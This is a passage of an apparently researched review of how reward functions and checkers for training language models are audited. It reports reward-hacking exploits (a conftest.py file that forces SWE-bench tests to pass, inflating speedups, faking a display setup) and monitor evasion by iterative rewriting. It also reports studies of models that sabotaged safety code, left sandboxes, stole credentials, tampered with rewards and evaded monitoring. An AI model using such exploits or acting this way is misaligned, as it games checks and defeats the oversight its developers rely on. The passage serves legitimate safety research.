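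Other questions are much harder to answer by reading the reward alone. One of the eight checks asks whether a reward accidentally encourages unwanted behaviour. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards other than these checks, but it calls this one impractical to carry out by hand in a domain as complex as driving. The boat race posed the same difficulty, since a reviewer could see that the rule left out the finish line but not that driving in a loop would earn a high reward.

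Reward code for language models is also much longer than a formula. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit of the checkers for 82 tasks in a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. The checkers contain about 43,000 lines of code, more than 500 per task. A language model read the code and wrote candidate answers, and a fault counted only if running the checker confirmed it. In 27 of the 82 tasks, the checker accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one.

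Another benchmark, MCP-Atlas, had little code to read because one model judge grades all 500 tasks. Reviewers had to run the judge to find that its verdict changed on 72 tasks when it was given exactly the same input again, and that on 47 tasks it rejected a correct answer that was worded differently.

Anthropic has used a model to review its reward code. For its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 its full training codebase. The model scored each training environment from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to encourage power-seeking or very broad goals in the world. No environment scored above 18, though the grader failed to run on a small minority of them. These low scores are reassuring only if the model would have given a high score to an environment that did encourage power-seeking. The scores also don't measure ordinary faults, such as a wrong answer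 key.

### Fuzzing

Programmers have long tested software by "fuzzing" it, running it on large numbers of generated inputs to provoke errors. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, used fuzzing to test reward checkers before any training. Ray wrote a lenient, faulty checker and a strict one for the same task, generated answers with known mistakes, and ran both checkers on each answer. An answer that only the lenient checker accepts is a likely false positive, which a person can examine.

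The tasks were simple arithmetic, short Python functions, and tool calls, which are structured requests (for example, to schedule a meeting) written in the JSON text format. Ray added one check at a time to each faulty checker and measured the share of wrong answers it still accepted.

| Task | Faulty checker | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted after each added check |
|---|---|---|---|
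| Arithmetic | Takes the first number it finds | 83% | Marked final answer: 23%. No contradictory answers: 23%. Tighter rounding: 0% |
| Tool calls | Looks only for the required fields | 87% | Right tool: 75%. Right values: 37%. No extra fields: 25%. No duplicate fields: 12%. Nothing around the JSON: 0% |
| Python functions | Accepts the expected text if the program prints it | 55% | Right return value: 26%. Hidden tests: 0% |

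A developer can use such a table to decide which repair to make first, but its results depend on the order in which the repairs were added. Rejecting contradictory answers made no difference to the arithmetic checker, for example, but might have if Ray had added it before the rule about marked answers.

Ray also ran existing open-source checkers on some of the generated answers. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers to the arithmetic tasks. In all 10, the right number appeared in the text but not as a clearly marked final answer, so a designer who cares only about the number might not count them as wrong. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60. Both accepted all 40 right answers, but the stricter checker could not parse 24 of the 100 answers, compared with 10 for Math-Verify, so the stricter checker might reject more right answers written in other formats.

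A third program, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls because it failed to parse any of them and so never applied its rules. Anyone who publishes a false-positive rate should therefore also report the share of answers the checker parsed.

The experiment was very small. Ray inserted the faults, chose the kinds of wrong answer and wrote the strict checkers, so the zeros in the table show only that those checkers handle the mistakes Ray thought of. A simple learning algorithm quickly exploited the faulty arithmetic checker, reaching an average reward of 0.97 although the strict checker accepted only 17% of its answers. But the algorithm chose from fixed answer templates, many of them exploits, whereas a language model has to invent its own. Fuzzing takes little effort and finds mistakes that somebody can list in advance. It would have caught the compiler that looked up its outputs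 only if somebody had listed a lookup table that ignores names.

### Agents that attack the checker

Language-model agents can search for exploits that nobody has listed. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, had three models attack 1,968 command-line tasks. The models were told to pass each task without solving it, and they saw the task description but not the checker's code. A model judge then removed any honest solutions. The attackers succeeded on 323 tasks (16%), and the researchers found no false positives when they checked the first 49 by hand.

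The percentage depends partly on how tasks are counted. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports the same total of 3,632 successful hacks, but across 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%. The task counts differ only for one family of overlapping collections, probably because the two papers treated duplicate tasks differently.

Many tasks had several weaknesses. In one, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed without doing so in three ways, and blocking one would have left the other two available. They installed an empty package with the right name, started a dummy process that looked like the display software, or replaced the command that reports resolutions with a script that printed the expected ones.

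Zhong and colleagues therefore built a loop of attack and repair:

1. A "hacker" model makes up to three attempts to earn full reward without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, a "fixer" model edits the checker to block the exploit.
3. A "solver" model attempts the task honestly, and the edit is kept only if it passes.

The loop stopped when the hacker failed three times in a row or after ten rounds. Gemini 3 Flash, a weak model, served as both the hacker and the fixer. Stronger models then attacked the repaired checkers.

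| Tasks | Attack | Success before repair | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, told about known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no hints | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Claude Opus 4.7, no hints | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, told about known exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal-Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no hints | 39% | 17% |

KernelBench tasks require fast programs for graphics processors and share one checker, so a repair made for one task protects the rest. Terminal-Bench tasks have their own tests and need more separate repairs, which probably explains much of the difference. In later work that improved on the Terminal-Bench result, Rajan reports that a hardening loop with an isolated checker cut the success rate of a newer attacker, Claude Opus 5, from 69.9% to 12.1%.

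The weak hacker had one advantage over the strong ones, since it could read the checker's code. KernelBench calculates

speedup = reference program's time / submitted program's time

so an attacker can raise the score by slowing the reference program. On one task, a hacker with access to the code did this and earned a reported speedup of 93,862. None of 49 attempts without the code found the trick, although the formula alone is enough to suggest it.

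The solver matters too. To save compute on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution. The fixer then blocked a legitimate way of loading code, but the reference solution did not load code that way, so it did not expose the error.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, gave the attacker much more information. Their system, BenchJack, uses a coding agent to read a benchmark's entire code, find where the grader relies on anything the tested model can influence, and write a working exploit. They reported that it found 219 flaws in ten well-known benchmarks and earned nearly full marks on nine of them without solving a task.

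The SWE-bench exploit was a nine-line "conftest.py", a file that pytest loads automatically. SWE-bench restores the official test files before grading but keeps any new files, so a patch can add a "conftest.py" that changes every test result to a pass.

BenchJack's results look far worse than the 16% that Zhong and colleagues found. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Zhong and colleagues' attackers hacked 13 of 89 tasks, while BenchJack hacked nearly all of what appear to be the same 89. The main reason is probably that BenchJack could read the checker and the other attackers couldn't. A policy in training usually can't read the checker either, but it makes many more attempts than an auditor does.

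Wang and colleagues also compared methods that take less work. Automatic searches for dangerous patterns, such as a command that runs the model's text as code, are quick but miss logic errors. A checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions covers more, but someone has to answer it again for every new benchmark and revision.

When a coding agent patched the benchmarks, nearly all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack searched again, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. After three rounds of patches, the share was below 10% on those four. BenchJack found no hackable tasks on two of them, though some may remain. Several of the other benchmarks ran the tested model and the grader in the same environment, which no patch could fix because the designers would have to separate the two.

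### Repair by people

Dan and colleagues needed 23 contracted engineers and 404 hours to repair or remove 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The engineers spent most of those hours on 200 tasks that two model-run audits had flagged, or about two hours per task. A final review of the whole set led to edits to 340 more, mostly in their grading files. At the same average of 0.55 hours across all tasks, a training set of 10,000 tasks would need about 5,500 hours of human review, or nearly three years of one person's work.

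The two audits found different faults. In one, a model compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution, and a human auditor reviewed the results. This audit flagged 161 tasks. In the other, a model studied failed attempts by strong coding agents and flagged 54 tasks. The comparison had missed 39 of these, because some faults become visible only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

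The engineers rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 tasks. More than half of these false alarms were about instructions that supposedly gave away the solution. An engineer had to cite the line that supported each decision, and a second engineer independently reviewed the most serious flags.

Dan and colleagues checked a repaired instruction by giving it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution. They kept the repair only if the engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. This is a good test of whether honest work can pass, but it can't show whether bad work can pass too, which helps explain why Rajan's attacker could still hack some of the repaired tasks.

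The project also exposed a fault in the shared grading system that reviewing individual tasks would not have fixed. The original system graded each solution in the sandbox the agent had just used, so a script that replaced Python with a program printing "PASSED" got full marks without changing any of the code being tested. Dan and colleagues now apply each patch to a clean copy before running the tests.

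### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

Review can fall behind during training because developers keep adding environments, whereas a benchmark stays fixed while engineers repair it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an unusually full account of how this can happen.

In February 2026, during reinforcement learning for its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. The habit had spread from environments whose prompts did mention one. The model also kept adding excessive disclaimers and caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, restarted from a copy of the model saved before it had learned these habits, and changed the environments.

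The honesty reward is easy to misjudge in review because honest answers often contain caveats. A reward that favours caveats could look sensible on ordinary responses and fail only once the policy starts adding unnecessary ones. Anthropic does not describe how the reward worked, so outsiders can't tell whether its written rule allowed this or a model grader misapplied the rule.

Anthropic already reviewed environments before training. In its risk update for Mythos Preview, it writes that this process caught numerous problems, including possible reward hacks. It adds that it had not measured how effective the process was and knew that some bad environments had got through.

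As a second safeguard, a monitor examined rollouts during training. In a test on realistic reward hacks, a key part of the monitor caught about 90% of the hacks often enough to report a severe problem. It was unreliable on hacks that looked like ordinary work, such as completing only the part of a task that would be graded, or stating a wrong answer so confidently that a model grader accepted it. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite some of the detected hacks to make them less noticeable. The monitor still reported all of them as severe after one rewrite, but about 40% escaped after up to 50 edits, with Mythos Preview able to see the monitor's reasoning between rounds. Anthropic considers the last test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor.

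By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and reward hacks and misconfigurations were appearing faster than it could filter or fix them. It had expanded its review system from a few classifiers to an automated review of every environment before and during training, but a person still had to decide what to do about each flag.

In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying code and the review process, and required all rewards and environments to follow an agreed specification. Environment owners used the time to test and repair their environments, and each repaired environment needed a new certification before it could return to training. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and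 misconfiguration.

A common specification can make rewards much easier to review. If every reward receives its inputs in the same form, one automatic test can cover all of them, whereas a reviewer facing hundreds of different designs has to work out each one separately.

Human reviewers still have to judge whether each warning is correct. In some cases they dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer. This mistake is understandable, since more than a fifth of the flagged tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were false alarms. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. Requiring a cited line and a second opinion, as Dan and colleagues did, might also help.

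Anthropic believes its work on environments is a major reason its released models behaved better in simulations than a model it deliberately trained on 80 hackable environments. It also suspects faults remaining in the environments contributed to incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. After these incidents came to light in July, it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Its account includes no fault rate for the environments after the April freeze, so it is hard to judge how much the new process improved them.

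### Reasoning text that reached the reward

One of the faults that led to the freeze was in configuration, not in any rule about what to reward. Several misconfigurations had given reward code access to the chain of thought, the reasoning that Claude models write out before they answer. Anthropic tries to keep this text away from the reward, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to hide what it is really thinking.

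The error affected about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. These episodes covered operating graphical programs, office work, and a small set of science and technology tasks. The same error had already affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that a simple check would probably have caught the error. Someone could have read the exact text that the reward function received in 100 random episodes. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that all 100 are clean is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. The reader would also have had to know that reasoning should not be there. An earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so a sample of the same size would have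 had less than a 1% chance of including an affected episode.

The post also suggests an automatic test. If x is the task, c the model's reasoning and y everything else it did, then a reward R that ignores the reasoning must satisfy

R(x, c, y) = R(x, c′, y)

for any replacement text c′. A tester can swap the reasoning, leave the rest alone and run the reward again. If the score changes by more than it does between ordinary repeat runs, the reasoning is affecting it. This test treats the whole system as a single unit, so it could detect a configuration error even where every reward function looks correct on its own.

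The post estimates that noticing the error would have taken a few hours of work, and that one or two people would have needed a few weeks at most to set up a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments before training. Both estimates are an outsider's guesses about a company's internal systems, and the post presents them as speculation.

Readers of the post disagreed about whether the leak mattered. One argued that code which checks whether an office task is complete would not need the model's reasoning, so leaking the reasoning to it would change nothing. Another replied that a model may have graded these tasks, and that such a grader might well give a lower score to a response whose reasoning states an intention to cheat. Anthropic is unsure of the effect but thinks the error plausibly had some impact on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. Swapping in different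 reasoning in the affected environments would show which rewards had depended on it.

The problem continued in later models. Commenters on the post put the figure at 7.8% of episodes for Opus 4.7 and describe a much smaller effect on Opus 4.8. According to Webull, an investment platform, Anthropic has since estimated that the problem affected at least 2.7% of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and new controls are meant to bring this below 0.1%.

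### Who writes the code

At Anthropic, individual environments have owners, while other teams handle monitoring and quality. The Redwood post speculates that the leak arose because many groups were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for keeping reasoning out of the reward in all of them. If so, a careful review of one group's code would not have prevented a leak in another's.

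Using code from outside suppliers further separates the people who run an environment from the people who know how it works. General Reasoning, for example, had to find for itself the solutions left within reach in Xiaomi's published tasks. Anthropic had a similar problem with evaluations it did not build. It reports that all four incidents it examined involving real computer systems happened in evaluations from the same outside partner. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. These were evaluations, not training tasks, but a developer that trains on a supplier's environments relies on the same kind of unchecked statement. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify that each cybersecurity evaluation is isolated before it begins, and to confirm that the task can be solved.

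Models increasingly write the code as well. In the KernelBench experiment by Zhong and colleagues, fixers shared their repairs across tasks, and the final checker for the first task contained model-written code from 13 other tasks. A reviewer can't ask the author why a line is there, and has to rely on comments, the change history and experiments. Running the code is especially important because most of the model-written tests in Rajan's study rejected the correct repair.

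Models now write checkers, attack them and judge the attacks, so a flaw that they all miss could get through every stage. Zhong and colleagues partly guarded against this by testing their KernelBench repairs with a model from another company and with exploits that people had discovered.

### Who outside a developer can review it

Anyone can download an open collection of environments and test it. Rajan spent about $46 on model fees to probe SWE-smith's training data and $27 for R2E-Gym's. Outsiders can also contribute fixes. After finding nine hackable tasks in DeepSWE, Rajan sent its maintainers a tested fix for each. Zhong and colleagues have released their 323 hackable environments along with the successful attacks, so other researchers can check the verdicts and reuse the attacks.

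Leading developers keep most of their production environments private, so outsiders have to rely on what the developers choose to describe. Anthropic has published incidents, percentages and the instructions it gave the model that looked for power-seeking incentives, but it removes some details to protect its intellectual property. For a pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic showed all the removed text to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and asked whether the removals were appropriate.

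METR is also investigating the incidents with real computer systems, under an agreement that initially lasts eight weeks. It can examine a wide range of transcripts and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic does not mention reward code in its description of this access. METR can learn a great deal about how a model behaved from transcripts and interviews, but it would need to run the rewards to repeat tests like the one that swaps the reasoning.

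The European Union's AI Act gives regulators a limited view of how models are rewarded. Its Annex XI lists the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep, including an account of what the model is designed to optimise for. Regulators can request this documentation, but developers do not have to publish it. A description of the training objectives could meet the requirement without including any reward code. Anthropic, for example, might have accurately written that one reward encouraged honesty, and a regulator would have learned nothing from this about the disclaimers.

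## What a reward's text does and does not predict about the trained model

A regulator with the full code of Anthropic's honesty reward would still have had to work out how training on it would change a model. Theory and small experiments give partial answers when the reward comes from a checker that makes errors. Training can also produce habits that no single reward describes, such as a general tendency to please graders, and these are much harder to predict from code.

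### Random errors

Researchers summarise a checker's errors with Youden's J, the same statistic that gives constant answers a score of zero:

J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate)

Suppose a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Then J = 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. A right answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one earns 0.2, a difference of 0.7, compared with 1 under a perfect checker. J is 0 if a checker accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative if it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate.

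Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for GRPO. They found that the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is the share of the policy's answers that are wrong, it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction of learning. When J is above zero, wrong answers eventually die out, and the errors affect only how long this takes. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate". They reversed rewards at random while training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks, and accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

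The delay depends on how hard the question is. If the policy answers correctly half the time, the checker in the example gives right answers an advantage 1.41 higher than wrong ones, compared with 2 higher under a perfect checker. If the policy is right only one time in ten, the gap is 1.58 instead of 3.33, less than half as large. Most of the answers are then wrong, and the false positives among them add noise that obscures the few correct answers.

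This may explain a result that Gupta and Joshi report from Rad and colleagues' experiments. At J = 0.3, accuracy ended at 16.0% when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives. Without errors, it reached 20.8%, so the errors also lowered the final result within a limited amount of training.

Some policies tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.9% without errors. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30%, although J was 0.4 and the theory therefore predicts only slower learning.

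### Errors the policy can trigger

A checker's random errors are fairly harmless because the policy can't learn to cause them. The checker accepts the same share of wrong answers whatever style the policy adopts. But most real checkers make mistakes on particular kinds of response, and the policy can learn to produce more of those responses.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can solve exactly, and added one fault at a time to a perfect checker. With the perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to nearly 90%.

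| Fault added to the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reverses some verdicts at random | Slower rise, usually to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting symbol | Slower rise, as the policy drops the symbol |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Much slower rise, as the policy first learns to avoid English or confuse the language detector |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Stalls at a lower level |
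| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Stalls at a lower level (64.3% in one case) |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Collapses (to 0.6% in one case) |

The last two checkers could be identical except for one word, so a reader would see the same fault in both and find no reason in the code to expect such different results. The results differed because of what each model already tended to write around the word. With "Certainly", the policy opened with the word and then usually did the sum correctly. With "python", it wrote a program it couldn't run and made up the output, such as −33.054 where the right answer was 79.637.

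Accuracy stalled in the milder cases because the policy had learned to trigger the fault almost every time. Nearly every rollout then received the reward, which left little training signal.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a pattern's "conditional advantage", which is the average advantage, under a perfect checker, of the responses that contain the pattern. If four of eight responses are right, each right one has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. If "Certainly" appears in three of them, two right and one wrong, its conditional advantage is +0.33. If "python" appears in only two, both wrong, its conditional advantage is −1.

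They then repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases as triggers. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while common phrases with a positive one usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage faded out and did no harm. A reviewer could estimate a phrase's frequency and conditional advantage before training by sampling the untrained model's responses, as Egashira and colleagues did with 10,240 responses. But the reviewer would need a way to recognise right answers and some idea of which patterns to look for.

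A checker with a lower error rate can even produce a less accurate model. One of the faulty checkers accepted any answer within a certain distance above or below the right one. Egashira and colleagues then removed half of this range, so the checker accepted errors on only one side. The new checker was strictly more accurate, yet both models ended up less accurate, especially the larger one. This is probably because errors on both sides tend to cancel out, while errors on one side teach the policy to aim consistently too high or too low.

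Using an exact checker every tenth step largely repaired the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using it every second step. In most of these runs, the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

This experiment used artificial faults and small models. In Zhang's study of ordinary weak tests, false positives inflated the reward on the training tasks but did little measurable harm to performance on unseen ones. Checkers with the same overall error rate can therefore have very different effects, and reading the written rule is not enough to predict which effect to expect.

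### Records that look the same either way

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) examines mathematically whether the training record can settle the question when the code doesn't. The paper treats training as a smooth movement of the policy's weights towards higher reward, with a fixed checker that accepts every right response and some wrong ones.

The reward can rise while correctness falls. Suppose the checker accepts 50% of responses at first and one in ten of these is wrong, so 45% of all responses are right. If it later accepts 60% but four in ten of these are wrong, only 36% of all responses are right.

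Moya and colleagues show that the wrong share of accepted responses grows whenever

leakage + q × d² > 0

Here q is the current wrong share, and d measures the difference between the weight changes that favour wrong accepted responses and those that favour right ones. Leakage is positive if learning to write right responses instead of rejected ones also favours wrong accepted responses over right ones. When leakage is negative, it works against the growth of errors. The other term can't be negative and rises with q, so errors that are already common can become more common as a result. Leakage and d depend on the policy's weights, which a reviewer of the checker would not see.

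Their second result is that no monitor relying only on the record of a training run can guarantee to find the wrong responses that the checker accepted, however much data it has. The record contains the prompts, the responses and the checker's verdicts. If the checker accepts a response, the record is the same whether the response is right or wrong, because correctness influences training only through the verdict.

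Audits of rollouts can still help, because a person who reads a response and recognises a stolen solution adds knowledge that the checker lacked. Moya and colleagues propose having auditors label some of the accepted responses as right or wrong, then using the labels to correct training. In their test on a language model, reward rose while correctness fell without the correction. Adding the correction reversed that trend.

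### When a proxy can't be hacked

A more ambitious goal is to prove before training that a reward is safe. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies when this is possible. It compares a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy, the reward used in training. The pair is "hackable" if some policy has a higher expected score than another under the proxy but a lower one under the true reward.

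Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is one point for each clean room. If the proxy leaves out the kitchen, it never reverses the true reward's ranking of two cleaning plans, although it sometimes scores unequal plans the same. If the proxy counts only the attic, the proxy and true reward form a hackable pair, because the proxy scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, and the true reward ranks them the other way.

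Even the two-room proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random, as language models do when they generate text. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans the kitchen. The first policy's expected proxy reward is 0.5 and the second's is 0, but their true rewards are 0.5 and 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are allowed, including randomized ones, any proxy can be hacked unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two rewards use different weights, and the difference is more than a change of scale, some small change in behaviour will usually raise one sum and lower the other.

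The result is less strict for a finite list of policies, where a useful proxy that can't be hacked always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by excluding the case where the policies' average behaviour varies along a single line. The guarantee might help a developer choose among a few finished models, but it doesn't cover training, which moves through a continuous range of policies.

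A reviewer can't prove that a proxy is unhackable by confirming that it is reasonable and free of bugs. Proving it would require a complete statement of what the designer wants and a proxy that agrees with that statement everywhere. A proof checker comes close when the designer wants only a proof of one formal statement, but nobody has a complete statement of what makes an answer helpful or a program well built.

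The theorem rules out a guarantee based on the reward alone, but it doesn't imply that training will go wrong. A pair counts as hackable even if training would never reach either of the two policies, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative. Any realistic assurance has to use information about the policy and how far training will move it, as well as the reward.

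### Rewards with no information

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) found that useless rewards can appear to help, whereas the studies discussed so far ask how faulty rewards do harm. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several rewards and measured its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark. Correct rewards raised accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, rewards for wrong answers by 24.1, and random rewards by 21.4.

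A random reward has a J of zero, so Rad and colleagues' equation predicts no systematic improvement. Shao and colleagues traced the gain to the model's existing habit of reasoning in Python code without running it. Its answers were more accurate when it did this, and the share of such responses rose during training from 65% to more than 90%, even with spurious rewards. The same rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models, which didn't reason this way or did so badly.

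The researchers suggest that random rewards produced gains because of GRPO's limit on the size of each update, which tends to favour tokens that the policy already considers likely. When they removed the limit's effect, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain. Rad and colleagues' basic equation does not include this limit.

Another explanation, from Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, is that the model had probably seen the test questions in pretraining. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 question, it could complete the rest word for word more than half the time. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised, correct rewards steadily improved its performance, but random and wrong ones did not. The two explanations are compatible, because in both, training brings out an ability or memory the model already had.

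Across the spurious-reward experiments and Egashira and colleagues' "python" experiment, writing code without running it helped one model and ruined another. Even a reviewer who correctly predicted that a reward would encourage this habit could not have told whether it would help or harm the model. The spurious rewards also show that rising benchmark scores are weak evidence that a reward measures the right thing. Repeating the training with another family of models and testing on new questions would give better evidence.

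### Right answers and the reasoning behind them

When a checker scores only the final answer, its code shows that the working earns no credit. People often still assume that the working must improve, since better reasoning should lead to more right answers.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tests this assumption with two measures. The first is how much the written reasoning affects the model's final answer. If the model would have given the same answer regardless, the reasoning was not important. The second is whether a reader who sees only the reasoning can tell what the answer must be.

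In experiments with Qwen2.5 models on reasoning puzzles, training on verifiable rewards raised accuracy but did not reliably improve either measure. Even with a correct checker and a more accurate model, a developer could therefore be wrong to treat the model's written reasoning as an account of how it found the answer. This matters for reviewers who read that reasoning for signs of cheating.

A small amount of fine-tuning on examples before the reinforcement learning helped. Adding both measures to the reward also helped, giving more meaningful reasoning at the same accuracy. Part of the problem is therefore that the original reward left out something the developer wanted. A reader of the code could have noticed the omission, but would have needed an experiment to learn whether it would matter.

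### Behaviour beyond the rewarded tasks

A reward may also change how a model behaves in situations unlike those in training. The preference for goblins, which spread from one personality to others, was a mild case. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes a more serious one from Anthropic.

Researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning in real coding environments they knew were vulnerable to cheating. Around the time the model learned to cheat, it began to behave badly in unrelated tests. For example, it sabotaged code meant for AI safety research in 12% of attempts, although the training had not rewarded sabotage.

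When the training prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated as before, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. A likely explanation is that a model learns something about what kind of agent it is when it cheats against instructions, but not when it cheats with permission. The reward code was the same in both cases, so a reviewer could not have predicted the difference from the code alone.

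Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), followed up the study in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They worked outside Anthropic's production training and released their code, which makes the effect easier for others to examine. As the "some" in the title suggests, the original result may not carry over in full.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a larger experiment. It trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments it knew were hackable, to approximate a real training run by a developer that had made little effort to prevent or detect reward hacking.

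The model learned to cheat in training, and some of its behaviour in later simulations was much worse. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it left its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside organisations' systems to get an answer key, even after describing one target as real. It was willing to tamper with its own reward, gave dangerous biological advice to satisfy a grader, and tried to evade safety monitoring to cheat. Its written reasoning expressed a strong wish to satisfy the grader or score highly.

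The model appeared well behaved when a test had no clear grader and no way to gain reward by misbehaving. Anthropic found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current task. Its misbehavior was narrower than what MacDiarmid and colleagues found, since their model did sabotage research. The larger model seems to have learned to pursue a high score on its current task by almost any means, without developing a general tendency to do harm.

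Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack in the same tests. This is evidence that the training caused the behaviour, but it does not separate the effect of hackable rewards from the effect of more reinforcement learning in general. A copy trained for as long on sound environments would be a better control. Anthropic tentatively concludes that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind recent cybersecurity incidents.

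The experiment gives reviewers more reason to look for small faults in rewards. A test suite that accepts a lookup table seems only to waste training, and nothing in it suggests that the trained model might attack other people's computers. The 80 environments presumably had many kinds of ordinary faults like this one. Anthropic's researchers also found it very hard to detect the model's misalignment with ordinary behavioural tests, so a developer who missed the faults in review might not notice the consequences before release.

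### Pleasing the grader

Anthropic's experiment deliberately used flawed environments. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to test whether reinforcement learning on a more usual mixture of environments also teaches models to care about the grader.

A model disposed to help users and one disposed to seek a high score usually behave the same way. To tell the two apart, researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research took copies of o3 from earlier and later in a single training run that did not include safety training. They taught each copy that its grader favoured one behaviour while its users or developers wanted another. The later copies more often chose the behaviour they had been taught the grader favoured.

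Earlier work had found a related change in o3's written reasoning. During a capabilities-focused part of training, before any safety training, the model reasoned more and more about how it might be assessed. The two results suggest that the tendency built up over the whole run, but neither shows which rewards were responsible.

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why this might happen. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. Suppose a developer splits training time equally among 1,000 kinds of task. A trick that works on one kind earns reward in only 0.1% of the training, while a habit of working out what the grader wants and doing it could earn reward in nearly all of it.

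Developers usually want variety in rewards because it makes a model more generally capable and less dependent on any one exploit. The same variety could also strengthen reward-seeking, even if nearly every reward is sound, because a model can earn reward from a sound grader by working out what that grader rewards. So far this is more a prediction than a measured effect. If it is right, a team could review 1,000 rewards separately, approve every one, and still miss that together they had taught the model to seek reward.

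### How often current models cheat

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) described models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores. The models could identify this as something users didn't want, and rejected such strategies when asked about them. Instructions did little to prevent cheating in one test listed in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original instructions, 95% when told to use only methods the designer probably intended, and 70% when told not to reward hack.

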